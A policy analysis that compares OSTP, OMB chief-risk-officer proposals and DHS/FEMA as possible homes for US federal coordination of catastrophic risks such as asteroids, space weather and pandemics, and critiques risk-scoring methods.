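OSTP does most of its coordinating through the National Science and Technology Council, which Clinton set up by executive order in 1993. Cabinet members belong to the council, but scientists and program managers from the agencies do the work in its subcommittees and working groups. They agree on a joint strategy, decide which agency will do what, and return to their agencies to carry it out, so OSTP needs only a few people for each subject.

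### Asteroids

Congress assigned the search for asteroids before it asked who should respond to one. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. In 2008 Congress gave OSTP two years to write a policy for warning the government about an approaching object and recommend who should be responsible for protecting the country. OSTP replied in 2010 by dividing the work among several agencies.

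An interagency group wrote the first national strategy in December 2016, the month before Obama left office. Trump's White House followed it with an action plan in June 2018, and Biden's issued an updated version in April 2023. The 2018 plan is especially good evidence for this model because the agencies' own experts were able to continue while OSTP had no confirmed director.

NASA and FEMA have held five tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented emergency. In the 2022 exercise, officials had about six months' warning of an asteroid heading for Winston-Salem, North Carolina, which was not enough time to deflect it. In 2024, they faced a 72 percent chance that an asteroid would hit Earth in 14 years. Participants wanted to send spacecraft early, but several doubted that anyone would fund a mission before the danger was more certain.

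In January 2025, astronomers estimated that 2024 YR4, an object about 60 meters across, had more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and NASA sent out the warnings its rules required. It did this within days of the mass dismissal at the NSC and didn't need the White House's help. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent in February and then fell almost to zero.

Coordination did not produce enough money, though. By the 2020 deadline, NASA had found only about 40 percent of the objects Congress wanted. In 2022 NASA proposed a delay of about two years for a space telescope designed for the search, to free money for other missions. The working group could describe the telescope as important, but it could not make NASA request the money.

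### Space weather

Space weather means the effects of solar eruptions on Earth and nearby space. A severe solar storm could damage satellites and cut off electricity over large areas. Trump mentioned space weather in his 2025 order, so it is one of the few hazards that both the NSC staff and the science office already cover.

An OSTP-led group published the first national space weather strategy in 2015, and Obama assigned duties to the agencies by executive order the following year. Trump's White House revised the strategy in 2019. In October 2020 Congress put much of the arrangement into law through the PROSWIFT Act. The act requires OSTP's director to coordinate federal work on space weather and mandates an interagency working group, and a president can no longer cancel those duties with a memorandum.

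| Duty | Asteroids | Space weather |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and forecast | NASA | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for civilians, Air Force for the military |
| Research | NASA | NASA and the National Science Foundation |
| Prevent or limit damage | NASA, with nuclear options studied by the Energy Department | Power and satellite companies, with federal regulators |
| Respond | FEMA | FEMA, with the Energy Department for the power grid |

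The agencies held their first full space-weather exercise on May 8 and 9, 2024. The strongest solar storm in about 20 years reached Earth on May 10. It disrupted the satellite navigation that many farmers use for planting, but the power grid held up. The exercise was luckily timed, though one day was too short to fix any problems it had revealed.

Asteroids and space weather suit OSTP unusually well. NASA and NOAA want the work, the physics is fairly well understood, and hardly anyone opposes it. OSTP has done worse with its overdue rules on dangerous pathogen research, which restrict what scientists can do and which no single agency can settle.

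### Choosing between them

The NSC staff has much better access to the president than OSTP does. Its head normally sees the president often and controls the agenda of the cabinet-level committee. Trump's 2025 memorandum doesn't list OSTP's director as an NSC member or regular invitee, so the director would need an invitation to raise a scientific warning there. The difference in access matters most when departments disagree, because OSTP has no comparable route for taking a dispute to the president.

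OSTP has more scientific skill than the NSC staff. Its staff can judge whether a forecast is sound, and its working groups include the people who run the telescopes and satellites. The NSC staff knows more about intelligence and diplomacy, which would be more useful for addressing the risk of nuclear war or a foreign weapons program. Addressing engineered pathogens requires both kinds of knowledge.

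The NSC staff is also the natural place to handle secret information. A coordinator who couldn't see intelligence on biological weapons would misjudge the risk. But secrecy makes it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes and for Congress to ask questions. OSTP's strategies for asteroids and space weather are public, so anyone can compare them with what the agencies later did.

Neither the NSC staff nor OSTP can do much by itself in an emergency, so both would rely on FEMA and other agencies. Reagan barred NSC staff from operational roles after the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s, in which they secretly ran an arms deal. OSTP has no warehouses or response teams.

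OSTP borrows many of its people too, and its staff shrank sharply in Trump's first year. Its working groups have coped better with turnover because most of the expertise stays in the agencies. The asteroid and space-weather strategies have lasted through changes of party in the White House, while the NSC's health directorate has not gone a decade without disruption. The difference probably reflects the hazards as much as the offices, since presidents have had little reason to disagree about asteroids.

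A president could use both, with OSTP's working groups judging the science and a small NSC directorate bringing disputes to the cabinet. Someone would still need final responsibility, or each office could wait for the other to act. The *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would give one person that responsibility for national resilience. It would amend the NSC's founding law to require the president to designate a chief resilience officer within the NSC, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters (2026). That would make the duty permanent, but the officer would still depend on a staff that a president can quickly dismiss.

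## Chief risk officers and the budget office

OMB has more influence over agencies' spending than the NSC staff or OSTP does. From 2016 until March 2026, it also required agencies to rank their own major risks using a method called enterprise risk management. A group of former officials and, separately, a serving official have proposed a chief risk officer in OMB to promote this work across the government. The method would need large changes before it could handle catastrophic risk, because agencies using it tend to rank rare disasters low and consider each danger only from their own point of view.

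In enterprise risk management, an organization manages all its major risks together instead of leaving each to a separate office. GAO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2016) gives an example in which one office may cope with a few vacancies, but vacancies in critical jobs across an agency could prevent it from doing its work. At the Transportation Security Administration, people regarded a new financial system as the responsibility of the finance and technology chiefs. Its failure would have affected the entire agency, so the chief risk officer persuaded a committee of senior officials to add the system to the agency's risk list and hear regular reports on it.

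Several of the first agencies to adopt the method did so after management failures. Federal Student Aid, which runs the government's student loans and grants, began in 2004, when it was still on GAO's list of high-risk programs because of poor financial controls. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) followed in 2013, after an inspector general criticized its handling of applications for tax-exempt status. Staff from several departments had formed an informal group in 2008 to exchange ideas, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016).

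### The annual cycle

In July 2016, OMB revised Circular A-123, its instructions on internal control (the checks that keep an agency's money and operations in order), to require enterprise risk management. The revised circular, *Management's Responsibility for Enterprise Risk Management and Internal Control* (2016), applied to every executive agency.

An agency's senior leaders first had to set its risk appetite, the amount of risk they would accept to pursue its mission. They did not have to publish a formal statement. Managers then set a risk tolerance for particular goals, meaning how far results could vary before someone had to act.

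The agency next drew up a risk profile, a ranked list of its most significant risks. The list had to cover threats to its strategic goals, operations, reporting and compliance with the law. Officials rated the impact and likelihood of each risk, usually as high, medium or low. They rated each risk twice, first as it would be without special action and then as it remained after the agency's current measures.

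In the circular's sample profile, an agency may miss its targets because the outside partners who deliver a program lack capacity. Officials rate both impact and likelihood as high. The agency gives the partners technical help, which lowers the likelihood to medium, and then proposes quarterly reports to monitor them. The profile lists the program office as the risk's owner.

The agency has three alternatives to reducing a risk in this way. It can accept the risk, avoid it by stopping the activity, or share it, for instance through insurance. The first profiles were due in June 2017. Agencies then had to update them every year and discuss them with OMB, partly so that the findings could inform the president's budget.

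The circular required formal internal controls only for risks rated at least medium for both impact and likelihood. Its suggested definition of medium likelihood was "more likely to occur than unlikely", and it gave no time period. A hazard with a 2 percent chance of occurring each year has about a 45 percent chance of occurring over 30 years, so its likelihood would count as low even over that period. Agencies could write their own definitions, and the circular told them to make contingency plans for disasters they could not prevent. But a rare catastrophe would normally fall outside the controls that agencies had to vouch for in their annual reports.

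It is hard to know how many agencies listed one, because agencies did not have to publish their risk profiles, which often contain confidential budget discussions.

### OMB makes it optional

On March 10, 2026, OMB (2026) replaced the circular and dropped enterprise risk management from its title. Agencies must still assess their internal controls and report on them every year. The new text says they should continue to manage risk, but it moves enterprise risk management, risk profiles and risk councils into a section on "best practices". In the cover letter, the OMB director says the aim is to combat fraud, waste and abuse, and complains that earlier versions deferred too much to outside bodies such as GAO.

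In *Adapting with agility to OMB's revised A-123 guidelines*, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which sells risk-management advice to agencies, presents the change as a return to the circular's core purpose. It argues that some agencies had put effort into lists and committees without checking whether their controls worked. That criticism may well be fair, but a narrower focus on controls gives agencies even less reason to study a disaster that none of them can control.

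Many programs will probably continue for a while. OPM, the government's personnel office, has a risk policy that still cites the 2016 circular as one of its authorities. Circular A-11, OMB's budget guidance, also covered strategic risk in 2016 and may still give agencies some related duties. But 49 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey said their agency had set up its program mainly to comply with Circular A-123, and much of that reason is now gone.

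### What agencies' chief risk officers do

A chief risk officer runs an agency's risk program and advises its leaders, while each program's managers remain responsible for its risks. The 2016 circular let agencies decide whether to appoint one. As of 2016, the chief risk officer at TSA reported directly to the agency's head and deputy head. The one at Federal Student Aid reported to its chief operating officer and had the equivalent of 19 full-time staff. The IRS and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had chief risk officers in 2017, according to AGA, an association for government financial managers. Federal News Network reported that the Census Bureau and the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service had also created the post.

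Guidehouse's *Government Enterprise Risk Management 2024 Survey Results* (2024), produced with an association of federal risk managers, drew responses from 48 federal organizations, including all 15 cabinet departments.

| Feature of the risk program | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A chief risk officer leads it | 73% |
| Its leader reports to the agency's head or deputy head | 44% |
| Its leader reports to the chief financial officer | 21% |
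| Its leader reports to the chief operating officer | 16% |
| It has ten or fewer staff, including contractors | 81% |
| It costs less than $1 million a year | 63% |
| The agency has integrated it highly or very highly with budgeting | 19% |

The sample was not random, and 65 percent of respondents worked in risk management, so the results may make the programs look better than they are. Even so, half of all respondents said their agency had integrated the program with budgeting only slightly or not at all. When asked to choose up to three of the most helpful improvements, 46 percent picked a clearer link between risk and the allocation of resources. Only 7 percent picked creating or strengthening the post of chief risk officer. Many already had a chief risk officer, but the answers suggest that holding the post doesn't give someone much influence over the budget.

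Programs whose leaders reported to the agency's head or deputy got better ratings. The reporting line may not be the cause, since an agency head who cares about risk is more likely both to have the risk officer report directly and to act on the officer's advice.

Agencies have also struggled to fit fairly familiar dangers into these programs. In 2019, 14 agencies told GAO that they had difficulty incorporating cyber risks, which they face every day. A danger that nobody in the agency has dealt with would presumably be harder to incorporate.

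### Why the scoring ranks catastrophes too low

Many organizations rank risks on a grid by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two numbers. Neither version of Circular A-123 requires this arithmetic, though the 2026 version recommends a risk matrix or similar chart.

If an agency scores risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, a routine computer failure rated 3 on both scores 9. A global catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact scores 5, so it ranks well below the computer failure.

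Expected loss, the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, can give the opposite answer. The dollar figures and probabilities below are hypothetical.

| | Computer failure | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 3 | 1 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Grid total | 9 | 5 |
| Chance each year | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage if it happens | $50 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $15 million | $1 billion |

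The catastrophe's expected loss is about 67 times that of the computer failure, but its score is only a little more than half as high. With these damage figures, the grid would rank the two correctly only if the annual chance of the catastrophe were below about one in 670,000.

The problem is treating the scores as quantities. In this example, an impact scored 5 is 200,000 times as bad as one scored 3, not five-thirds as bad as the scores would imply. The top score also has no upper limit, so a failed $2 billion project and a $10 trillion catastrophe could both get a 5. Similarly, the lowest likelihood score may cover both a one-in-100 chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

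Officials would fix most of this by writing each figure as a power of ten and adding the exponents, which is equivalent to multiplying the original figures. The computer failure has a chance of about 10<sup>−0.5</sup> and a cost of about 10<sup>7.7</sup> dollars, so its exponents add up to 7.2. The catastrophe has a chance of 10<sup>−4</sup> and a cost of 10<sup>13</sup> dollars, so its exponents add up to 9. RAND's assessment already sorted deaths by powers of ten.

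This fix requires a probability estimate, and RAND gave none for an AI catastrophe. For risks without an estimate, it might be better to drop the ranking and require a plan for any with the highest possible impact, however unlikely.

The grid also has some merit, because expected loss measures how bad a problem is but not what an agency can do about it. If $1 million would prevent the computer failure and nothing would prevent a supervolcanic eruption, a sensible manager would fix the computers first. But the eruption's low score doesn't mean that nobody needs to plan for it.

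### Risks that appear on nobody's list

An agency's risk profile is not designed to count the $10 trillion loss in the example, which would fall on the whole world. Circular A-123 defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the agency's own objectives. Under the 2016 version, an impact was high if it could prevent the agency from achieving one or more of its goals, or severely impair its ability to do so. An event that shut down one agency's main program could therefore get the same rating as one that killed a billion people.

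For a power failure lasting months across much of the country, the Energy Department might list damage to the grid and the health department might list the strain on hospitals. Each could reasonably rate its own part as a medium risk. But many of the deaths would come from the failures happening together, as water pumps stopped and hospitals ran out of fuel. No agency has a duty to add up the effects, so the combined disaster may not appear in any agency's risk profile.

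Some new dangers, including the ones that Livermore found hard to assign to any agency, may not fit any agency's goals at all.

GAO advises agencies to list risks even when they don't control the source, which helps a little, but the advice still concerns risks to an agency's own goals. The 2024 survey gave respondents 14 categories of risk, including cybersecurity, fraud and reputation. The categories closest to a global catastrophe were probably business continuity and environmental risk, and hardly anyone chose either as one of the greatest current threats to their agency's mission.

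(In the 2020 survey, half of respondents said their risk program was highly or extremely engaged in their agency's response to COVID-19, as Guidehouse reported. That shows the programs could be useful once a pandemic had begun, but not that they had prepared anyone for it.)

Agency risk officers are right to focus on their own agency's work. The IRS, for example, should worry mainly about collecting taxes. But it would be a mistake to combine the agencies' risk lists and assume that the result covers the country's risks.

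### Proposals for a federal chief risk officer

In July 2020, the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council (ACT-IAC), which brings together government and the technology industry, called for an enterprise risk officer in OMB. Former officials from both parties' administrations had developed the recommendation for whoever won that year's presidential election. FCW's *Does the White House need a new risk management chief?* (2020) reports that their main example was the pandemic shortage of masks and other protective equipment. Such an officer could have helped agencies manage supply chains and plan for a rapid increase in American manufacturing.

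Robert Shea, a co-chair of the project's steering committee, told FCW that earlier work on risk had concentrated on financial controls and individual missions. The new officer would look at risks to the government's mission as a whole, which in principle would address the gap between agencies' lists. But i360Gov described the job differently, as leading efforts to measure threats to data, information technology and intellectual property. An officer responsible for both would probably spend most of their time on cybersecurity, which agencies already rank first.

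A year later, Tom Brandt, then the chief risk officer of the IRS, made a more detailed proposal in *Getting to Ten Will Require More Government-wide Support and Action* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2021). He wrote that agencies' progress had been very uneven and that some good programs had faded after their leaders changed. He also wrote that agencies would lose interest in identifying risks if nobody asked about the results or helped pay for a response.

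The federal chief risk officer Brandt proposed would set minimum standards for agencies, help them work together on shared risks and press for better use of their findings. Every OMB budget examiner would ask agencies for their risk profiles, and congressional committees would ask about the profiles at budget hearings. Brandt also suggested that each administration publish its own list of high risks, because officials may dismiss GAO's list as somebody else's opinion. OMB had tried keeping such a list long before, with little success.

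A list built from agencies' profiles, as Brandt wanted, would miss any risk the agencies had left out. For catastrophic risk, the officer would have to begin with the hazards, work out how each would affect the country, and then assign an agency to deal with that hazard. The National Risk Register that Trump ordered in 2025 could be a starting point.

### Objections to the post

Brandt expected resistance from agencies that had made little progress and from officials who feared the consequences of sharing their risks more openly. Agencies would also resent extra scrutiny without extra money. Brandt thought placing the officer in OMB would ease these fears because OMB could connect the risk work to budgets. But this placement might make some of them worse, since an official who admits a serious weakness to OMB could either get money to fix it or give a budget examiner a reason to cut the program.

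Another objection is that the people who run a program should manage its risks. David Mader, who led the work on the 2016 circular at OMB, had been an executive at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Mader told Federal News Network that the firm had no risk officer because the partners in charge of each business unit had to certify every month that they had dealt with its risks. This works when each risk belongs to a unit, but it doesn't cover dangers that fall between units, which are the main reason to want a federal officer.

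A federal risk officer's hardest problem would be authority over departments. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB's A-123 rewrite to flip risk management on its head* (2015) asked whether a risk manager could "go into someone's silo" and take control of how it worked. A federal officer would face the same question with whole departments. Neither ACT-IAC nor Brandt specified a legal power over budgets like the drug director's certification. The officer would depend on OMB's director to use the budget office's influence, and a director looking for savings might not want to use it to prepare for a rare disaster.

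The 2026 revision makes that dependence look riskier. Brandt had hoped that federal enterprise risk management would be thriving by its tenth anniversary in July 2026, but OMB made it optional four months earlier, without needing a vote in Congress. If OMB had also created a chief risk officer by circular, it could have abolished the post the same way.

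## The Department of Homeland Security as a home

An office for catastrophic risk at DHS could build on duties the department already has. The 2022 Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator responsible for the risk assessment, the strategy for civilians and the exercise. Congress could give those duties to a permanent office with a short amendment and a budget.

DHS has tried this kind of office before. Since 2007 it has had one office for risk in general, another for risks to infrastructure and a third for weapons of mass destruction. Congress closed the first within five years, and the second has faced repeated proposals for deep cuts.

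### The department's risk offices

The Office of Risk Management and Analysis began as a unit that studied risks to physical infrastructure. DHS's *Implementation of the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act And Other Organizational Changes*, a notice from January 2007, widened the unit's work to cybersecurity and other homeland security risks. From March 31 that year, the office's head reported directly to the under secretary in charge of protecting infrastructure.

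The office mostly set standards for other parts of the department. For example, it ran the committee that produced a dictionary of risk terms, whose second edition added 50 terms to the original 70 or so (DHS 2010). The Secretary also told it to help the rest of DHS measure risks.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an outside review of the department's risk work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that most of the office's staff had joined without experience in risk analysis. Security clearances took 6 to 12 months, which made it hard to compete with private employers for specialists. When the reviewers discussed risk with other parts of DHS, people rarely mentioned the office. The reviewers said the office might have been using a light touch on purpose, but also suspected it wasn't adding much.

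In May 2011, the House Appropriations Committee repeated many of the review's criticisms in its *FY 2012 Homeland Security Full Committee Report* (2011). The committee still considered the program critical to the whole department and proposed to keep its funding unchanged, within a management account of $42.5 million. But the final spending law for fiscal year 2012 required DHS to eliminate the program. In *Statement for the Record*, Beers (2012) told the House that the program's core function would move to the department's policy office.

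The work continued at DHS, partly through contractors. In 2016 the policy office asked RAND to compare natural and human-made hazards so that DHS could set priorities, and RAND published the results in 2018. GAO's *Clearer Roles and Responsibilities for the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans* (2018) found that the office coordinated strategy well but was unclear about its role in making policy across the department.

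DHS set up the National Risk Management Center in 2018, and the center is now part of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The center coordinates analysis of cyber and physical threats to critical infrastructure, according to Defense One (2025). Its job is narrower than the first office's, but it includes failures that spread from one system to another, such as a power cut that stops water pumps.

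In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the center by 35 positions and $70 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). DHS planned to do this by "eliminating initiative planning and coordination efforts". TechTarget reports a larger cut of $97.4 million, or 73 percent of the center's budget. In either case, the administration wanted to remove much of the coordinating work that a catastrophic-risk office would need.

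The department's work on weapons of mass destruction has also moved between offices. In 2007 DHS put biodefense in its Office of Health Affairs, taking two programs from the science directorate and a third from the infrastructure office. About ten years later, it combined most of that work with nuclear detection in a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress wrote into law in December 2018. The law authorized the office for only five years, so the authorization needed renewal by the end of 2023. The office focuses mainly on attacks inside the United States with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It could contribute to a catastrophic-risk program, but someone else would have to cover asteroids, volcanoes and war between nuclear powers.

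### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS breaks a risk into three parts. In its 2009 guidance for grants, threat was the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability was the relative exposure to one, and consequence was the expected impact. The department often multiplied them:

Risk = T × V × C

Suppose a train station has a 10 percent chance of an attack this year, an attack would succeed half the time, and a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million a year.

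The National Research Council thought it reasonable to divide risk into these parts but wrong to multiply them for terrorism. Multiplication assumes that each part stays the same when another changes. That is often roughly true of natural hazards, but terrorists look for poorly defended targets, so weaker defenses make an attack more likely.

Suppose the city has a second, identical station, so the total risk is $100 million. The city posts guards at the first station, cutting an attacker's chance of success there to 10 percent. The formula now puts the first station's risk at $10 million and the total at $60 million. But if the attackers switch to the second station, the first station's risk falls to zero, while the second's chance of an attack doubles to 20 percent and its risk rises to $100 million. The city's total risk is then the same as it was before the guards were posted.

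The reviewers wanted DHS to write the formula as Risk = f(T, V, C). This means only that risk depends on all three parts, and leaves analysts to work out how the parts affect one another. The reviewers suggested methods such as game theory, which models how an opponent would respond to each defense.

The same difficulty applies to some global catastrophes. Someone designing a pathogen could choose one that existing vaccines don't stop, so a vaccine stockpile might change the threat as well as the vulnerability. Preparing for an asteroid, by contrast, doesn't change its path.

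DHS analysts also used the formula inconsistently, sometimes adding its three parts instead of multiplying them. They rarely mentioned uncertainty when they met the reviewers, and some of their models gave precise results from very little evidence. They tended to overlook harms that are hard to count, such as social disruption, even though disruption may be a terrorist's main aim.

The reviewers looked at six examples of the department's models and methods. They judged only the work on natural hazards, mostly earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, good enough to support decisions. They advised placing "only low confidence" in most of the department's other risk analyses. Their review is now 16 years old and concentrated on terrorism, so it isn't enough to judge how good DHS's analysts are today. The reviewers also worried that staff who outsource technical work to contractors eventually lose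 the ability to judge it. That concern is still relevant, because DHS again relied on RAND for the assessment that the 2022 Act required.

The reviewers also advised DHS not to combine all its risks into one number, because the department had no sound way to put such different harms on a single scale. They considered the weight given to each kind of harm a political question, and preferred to compare risks side by side, with deaths, costs and other effects kept separate. On that view, RAND was right to leave out the total that Congress had requested in the Act.

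The reviewers were more hopeful about comparing measures that reduce several risks at once. Food reserves, for example, might help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a catastrophic-risk office could compare them with other measures without first deciding which of the three was the worst danger.

### The idea of a national risk officer

In 2009 Tina Gabbrielli, director of the risk office, suggested to the reviewers that the Secretary of Homeland Security could serve as the "country's chief risk officer". A staff member of the House homeland security committee also liked the idea of a national chief risk officer.

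The reviewers rejected the idea. Agencies assess risks to health, buildings and technology in different ways, and a single office with all the necessary expertise would have to be very large. OMB had already drafted a single approach to risk assessment for all agencies, then withdrawn it after the National Research Council criticized it. The reviewers also thought DHS a poor choice because it suffered from "shifting personnel and priorities". They wanted DHS to be good at managing its own risks before anyone considered making it responsible for other agencies' risks.

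The point about expertise is a convincing objection to an office that would do all the analysis itself, but less so to a coordinator who would rely on NASA for asteroids and the health department for pandemics, and would mainly check that somebody had done the work. Such a coordinator would need steady support from the Secretary, however, so the doubts about DHS would still apply.

### The national risk assessment of 2011

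The department's next major assessment, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), avoided several of these mistakes. It supported a presidential directive on national preparedness. The Secretary led the work, with help from the intelligence agencies, the Attorney General's office and others. They chose 23 events that could test the whole country's preparedness: nine natural events, four accidents and ten deliberate attacks.

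An event usually had to pass a threshold to count, and the thresholds were low by the standards of global catastrophe. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. A dam failure had to kill at least one person. Accidental food contamination had to hospitalize at least 100 people and require a response from several states, while a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. Some events had no minimum, because they might shock the country even if they did little physical damage. The paper submitted to the UN's disaster office puts the minimum for a global catastrophe at $10 trillion, 100,000 times the threshold for a hurricane.

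The assessment handled uncertainty more carefully than much of the department's earlier work. Participants gave low, high and best estimates of how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do. They considered six kinds of harm, including deaths, economic costs and psychological distress, and did not add them together. They compared risks only to within a factor of ten and reported only differences that remained significant despite the uncertainty. Where the numbers were too weak, as with the frequency of severe solar storms, they described the risk in words.

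Outsiders can't check most of the results because DHS classified them. The estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks came from the department's terrorism risk assessment, according to a draft update, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015). The National Research Council had warned in 2008 against basing decisions on the department's model of biological terrorism, and in 2010 it still called for much deeper changes to that model.

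The 2011 list covers the 2022 Act's hazards only in part:

| Hazard named in the 2022 Act | Closest event in the 2011 assessment | What the assessment left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Terrorists detonate an improvised weapon in a major city | Attacks by other countries |
| Severe pandemic | Influenza that makes a quarter of the population ill | Other diseases |
| Supervolcano | Eruption in the Pacific Northwest | An eruption large enough to affect the world |
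| Asteroid or comet | None | The whole hazard |
| Abrupt climate change | Individual floods, hurricanes and wildfires | The long-term trend |
| Emerging technologies | Biological attacks and cyberattacks by hostile groups | Laboratory accidents and AI |

Some of these gaps were deliberate. Participants included only events with a clear beginning and end and a direct connection to homeland security. They left out gradual changes in the economy, population and environment, but thought later versions should include them. DHS also acknowledged that estimates based on past events might not adequately capture unlikely disasters with very large consequences, which are the main subject of the 2022 Act.

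The assessment concluded that a severe influenza pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. It advised planners to consider other diseases too, but did not assess them. COVID-19, which is not influenza, later killed more than a million Americans.

The time horizon was also short. The 2011 assessment covered only five years. The update, *SNRA Findings* (2015), covered three to five years and added some long-term trends. The 2022 Act requires estimates covering 30 years, so an office at DHS couldn't meet that requirement just by updating this work.

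Still, the assessment had one advantage over *Global 2000* and most other foresight reports: planners were waiting for it. They used it to choose the "core capabilities" in the National Preparedness Goal, the things the country should be able to do in an emergency. DHS also intended the assessment's list of events to help states and cities assess their own risks.

### What DHS could offer

A DHS office could use the same planning system for global catastrophes. The department already has to add a strategy for civilians to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. It could also ask states to include a year of failed harvests or a pandemic worse than COVID-19 in their assessments. That would cost little and show which states had no plan for such events.

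FEMA would be even more useful after a catastrophe had begun. A White House coordinator could write a plan for delivering food and water, but would have to ask FEMA to carry it out. FEMA's staff also work with states during every large hurricane or flood, so they know more than most federal officials about what local governments can do for themselves.

The rest of the department has many contacts outside Washington. In 2012 Beers reported that it had infrastructure advisers in all 50 states and Puerto Rico. It supported more than 40 councils, whose members included over 200 trade associations. During a long power failure, DHS would need to know which companies could restart pumps and who had spare transformers. The NSC staff and OSTP have no comparable field network.

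These strengths matter most for hazards that nobody can prevent, such as a supervolcano.

### Limits on the department's authority

For most other hazards, preventing a catastrophe is the job of other departments, such as the Pentagon or the Department of Health and Human Services. The Secretary of Homeland Security is formally the equal of the heads of those departments but in practice has little leverage over them, and the 2022 Act gives the Secretary no new power over them.

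In 1997 the Pentagon resisted the White House drug director, who had legal power over its budget request. The Pentagon would have even less reason to follow a DHS office without that power. The office could point out that the country was spending too little on preventing engineered pandemics, but it couldn't make the health department request more money. It would probably concentrate on response, which is most of what DHS controls, even where prevention would save more lives for the same money.

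The Secretary also has many other problems. DHS combined 22 agencies after the September 2001 attacks, and GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in 2003, according to *DHS Management*. GAO later narrowed that listing to matters such as purchasing and staffing, so the department has made progress. But its priorities depend heavily on current politics. The National Research Council found its risk work weighted toward terrorism, and more recently the emphasis has been on immigration. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would give another $18.5 billion to the border agency and $10 billion to immigration enforcement, while cutting $1.3 billion from FEMA, according to ASIS International's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*.

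A president may have good reasons for such choices, and voters can judge them. But DHS has sometimes set priorities without considering risk, which would be a problem for a catastrophic-risk office. GAO found that when DHS chose its most important initiatives for fiscal year 2012, it considered various factors but not risk information, contrary to its own guidance. An office inside the department could produce an excellent assessment and still have no influence on the Secretary's budget.

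### The FEMA Review Council

FEMA's future has become another reason for caution. Trump's FEMA Review Council approved its final report on May 7, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The council's members included the emergency directors of Florida and Texas and the mayor of Tampa (Florida Division of Emergency Management, *FEMA Review Council Final Report*, 2026). Unsurprisingly, they concentrated on storms, floods and disaster funding.

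The council wanted the federal government to get involved in fewer disasters and states to do more of the work, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). States could, for instance, run their own long-term housing programs for survivors. "States, figure it out," said Kevin Guthrie, Florida's emergency director, in WTOP's *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes sweeping changes to federal disaster support* (2026). The council also recommended reassessing FEMA's staffing and giving states and localities more say over training. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that the council expected the changes to take two to three years and that at least half of them need action by Congress.

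These changes could help with the 2022 Act's duties if FEMA used the time it saved on smaller disasters to plan for very large ones. That would fit the administration's view that federal effort should go to events no state can manage alone.

But the Act requires planners to prepare for a case in which state and local governments are largely unable to function. If FEMA gives more of its work to the states, it will have fewer people and supplies for that case, and its staff would get less practice, since they learn their jobs on ordinary disasters. The annex would need to specify which capacities FEMA must keep even if states handle nearly everything else.

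Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term in August 2026 (Frank 2026), after more than 18 months of temporary leaders. On November 19, Hamilton told a House panel that FEMA "must be reformed in an immediate, commonsense and lasting way" but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

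A leaked FEMA memo outlined a plan to wind down routine disaster assistance within six months. David Richardson, a former acting head of FEMA, approved of the aim in *Last Chance* (2026) but doubted that the plan would work without far deeper staff cuts. He argued that FEMA's headquarters had about 6,000 people and needed no more than 1,000 to do the seven or eight essential tasks that the law requires. Whether or not that number is right, an agency reduced so far would probably put its remaining staff on tasks with deadlines, and the 2022 Act's annex has no deadlines.

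### An independent FEMA

Congress has been considering a different change, the FEMA Act, which would take the agency out of DHS (Recamara 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). FEMA was independent until the reorganization that followed the September 2001 attacks (Federation of American Scientists, *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*). Supporters told a House hearing in July 2026 that the bill would make it easier for survivors and local governments to get help (Newhouse 2026). The bill passed in committee in 2025 but still had not had a floor vote when Davidson (2026) reported on it in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*.

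An independent FEMA might be a better home for some of the 2022 Act's duties. Its head could take a problem directly to the president instead of competing with immigration enforcement for the Secretary's attention. The agency would still have no authority over the Pentagon or the health department.

The move would also split the Act's work between two agencies. The science directorate and CISA would presumably stay at DHS, and most of the emergency planners would leave. Unless Congress reassigned the duties, the Secretary would have to write a strategy for civilians that depended on another agency's staff, and the Administrator couldn't test the strategy until the Secretary had finished it. Congress could avoid this by giving the annex and the exercise to FEMA and letting DHS contribute to the assessment.

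### Cuts to the analysts

The cuts at CISA affect the assessment more than the exercise. The agency lost about a third of its workforce after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director later planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, so the administration may have decided that the losses went too far. But the 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions, including 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

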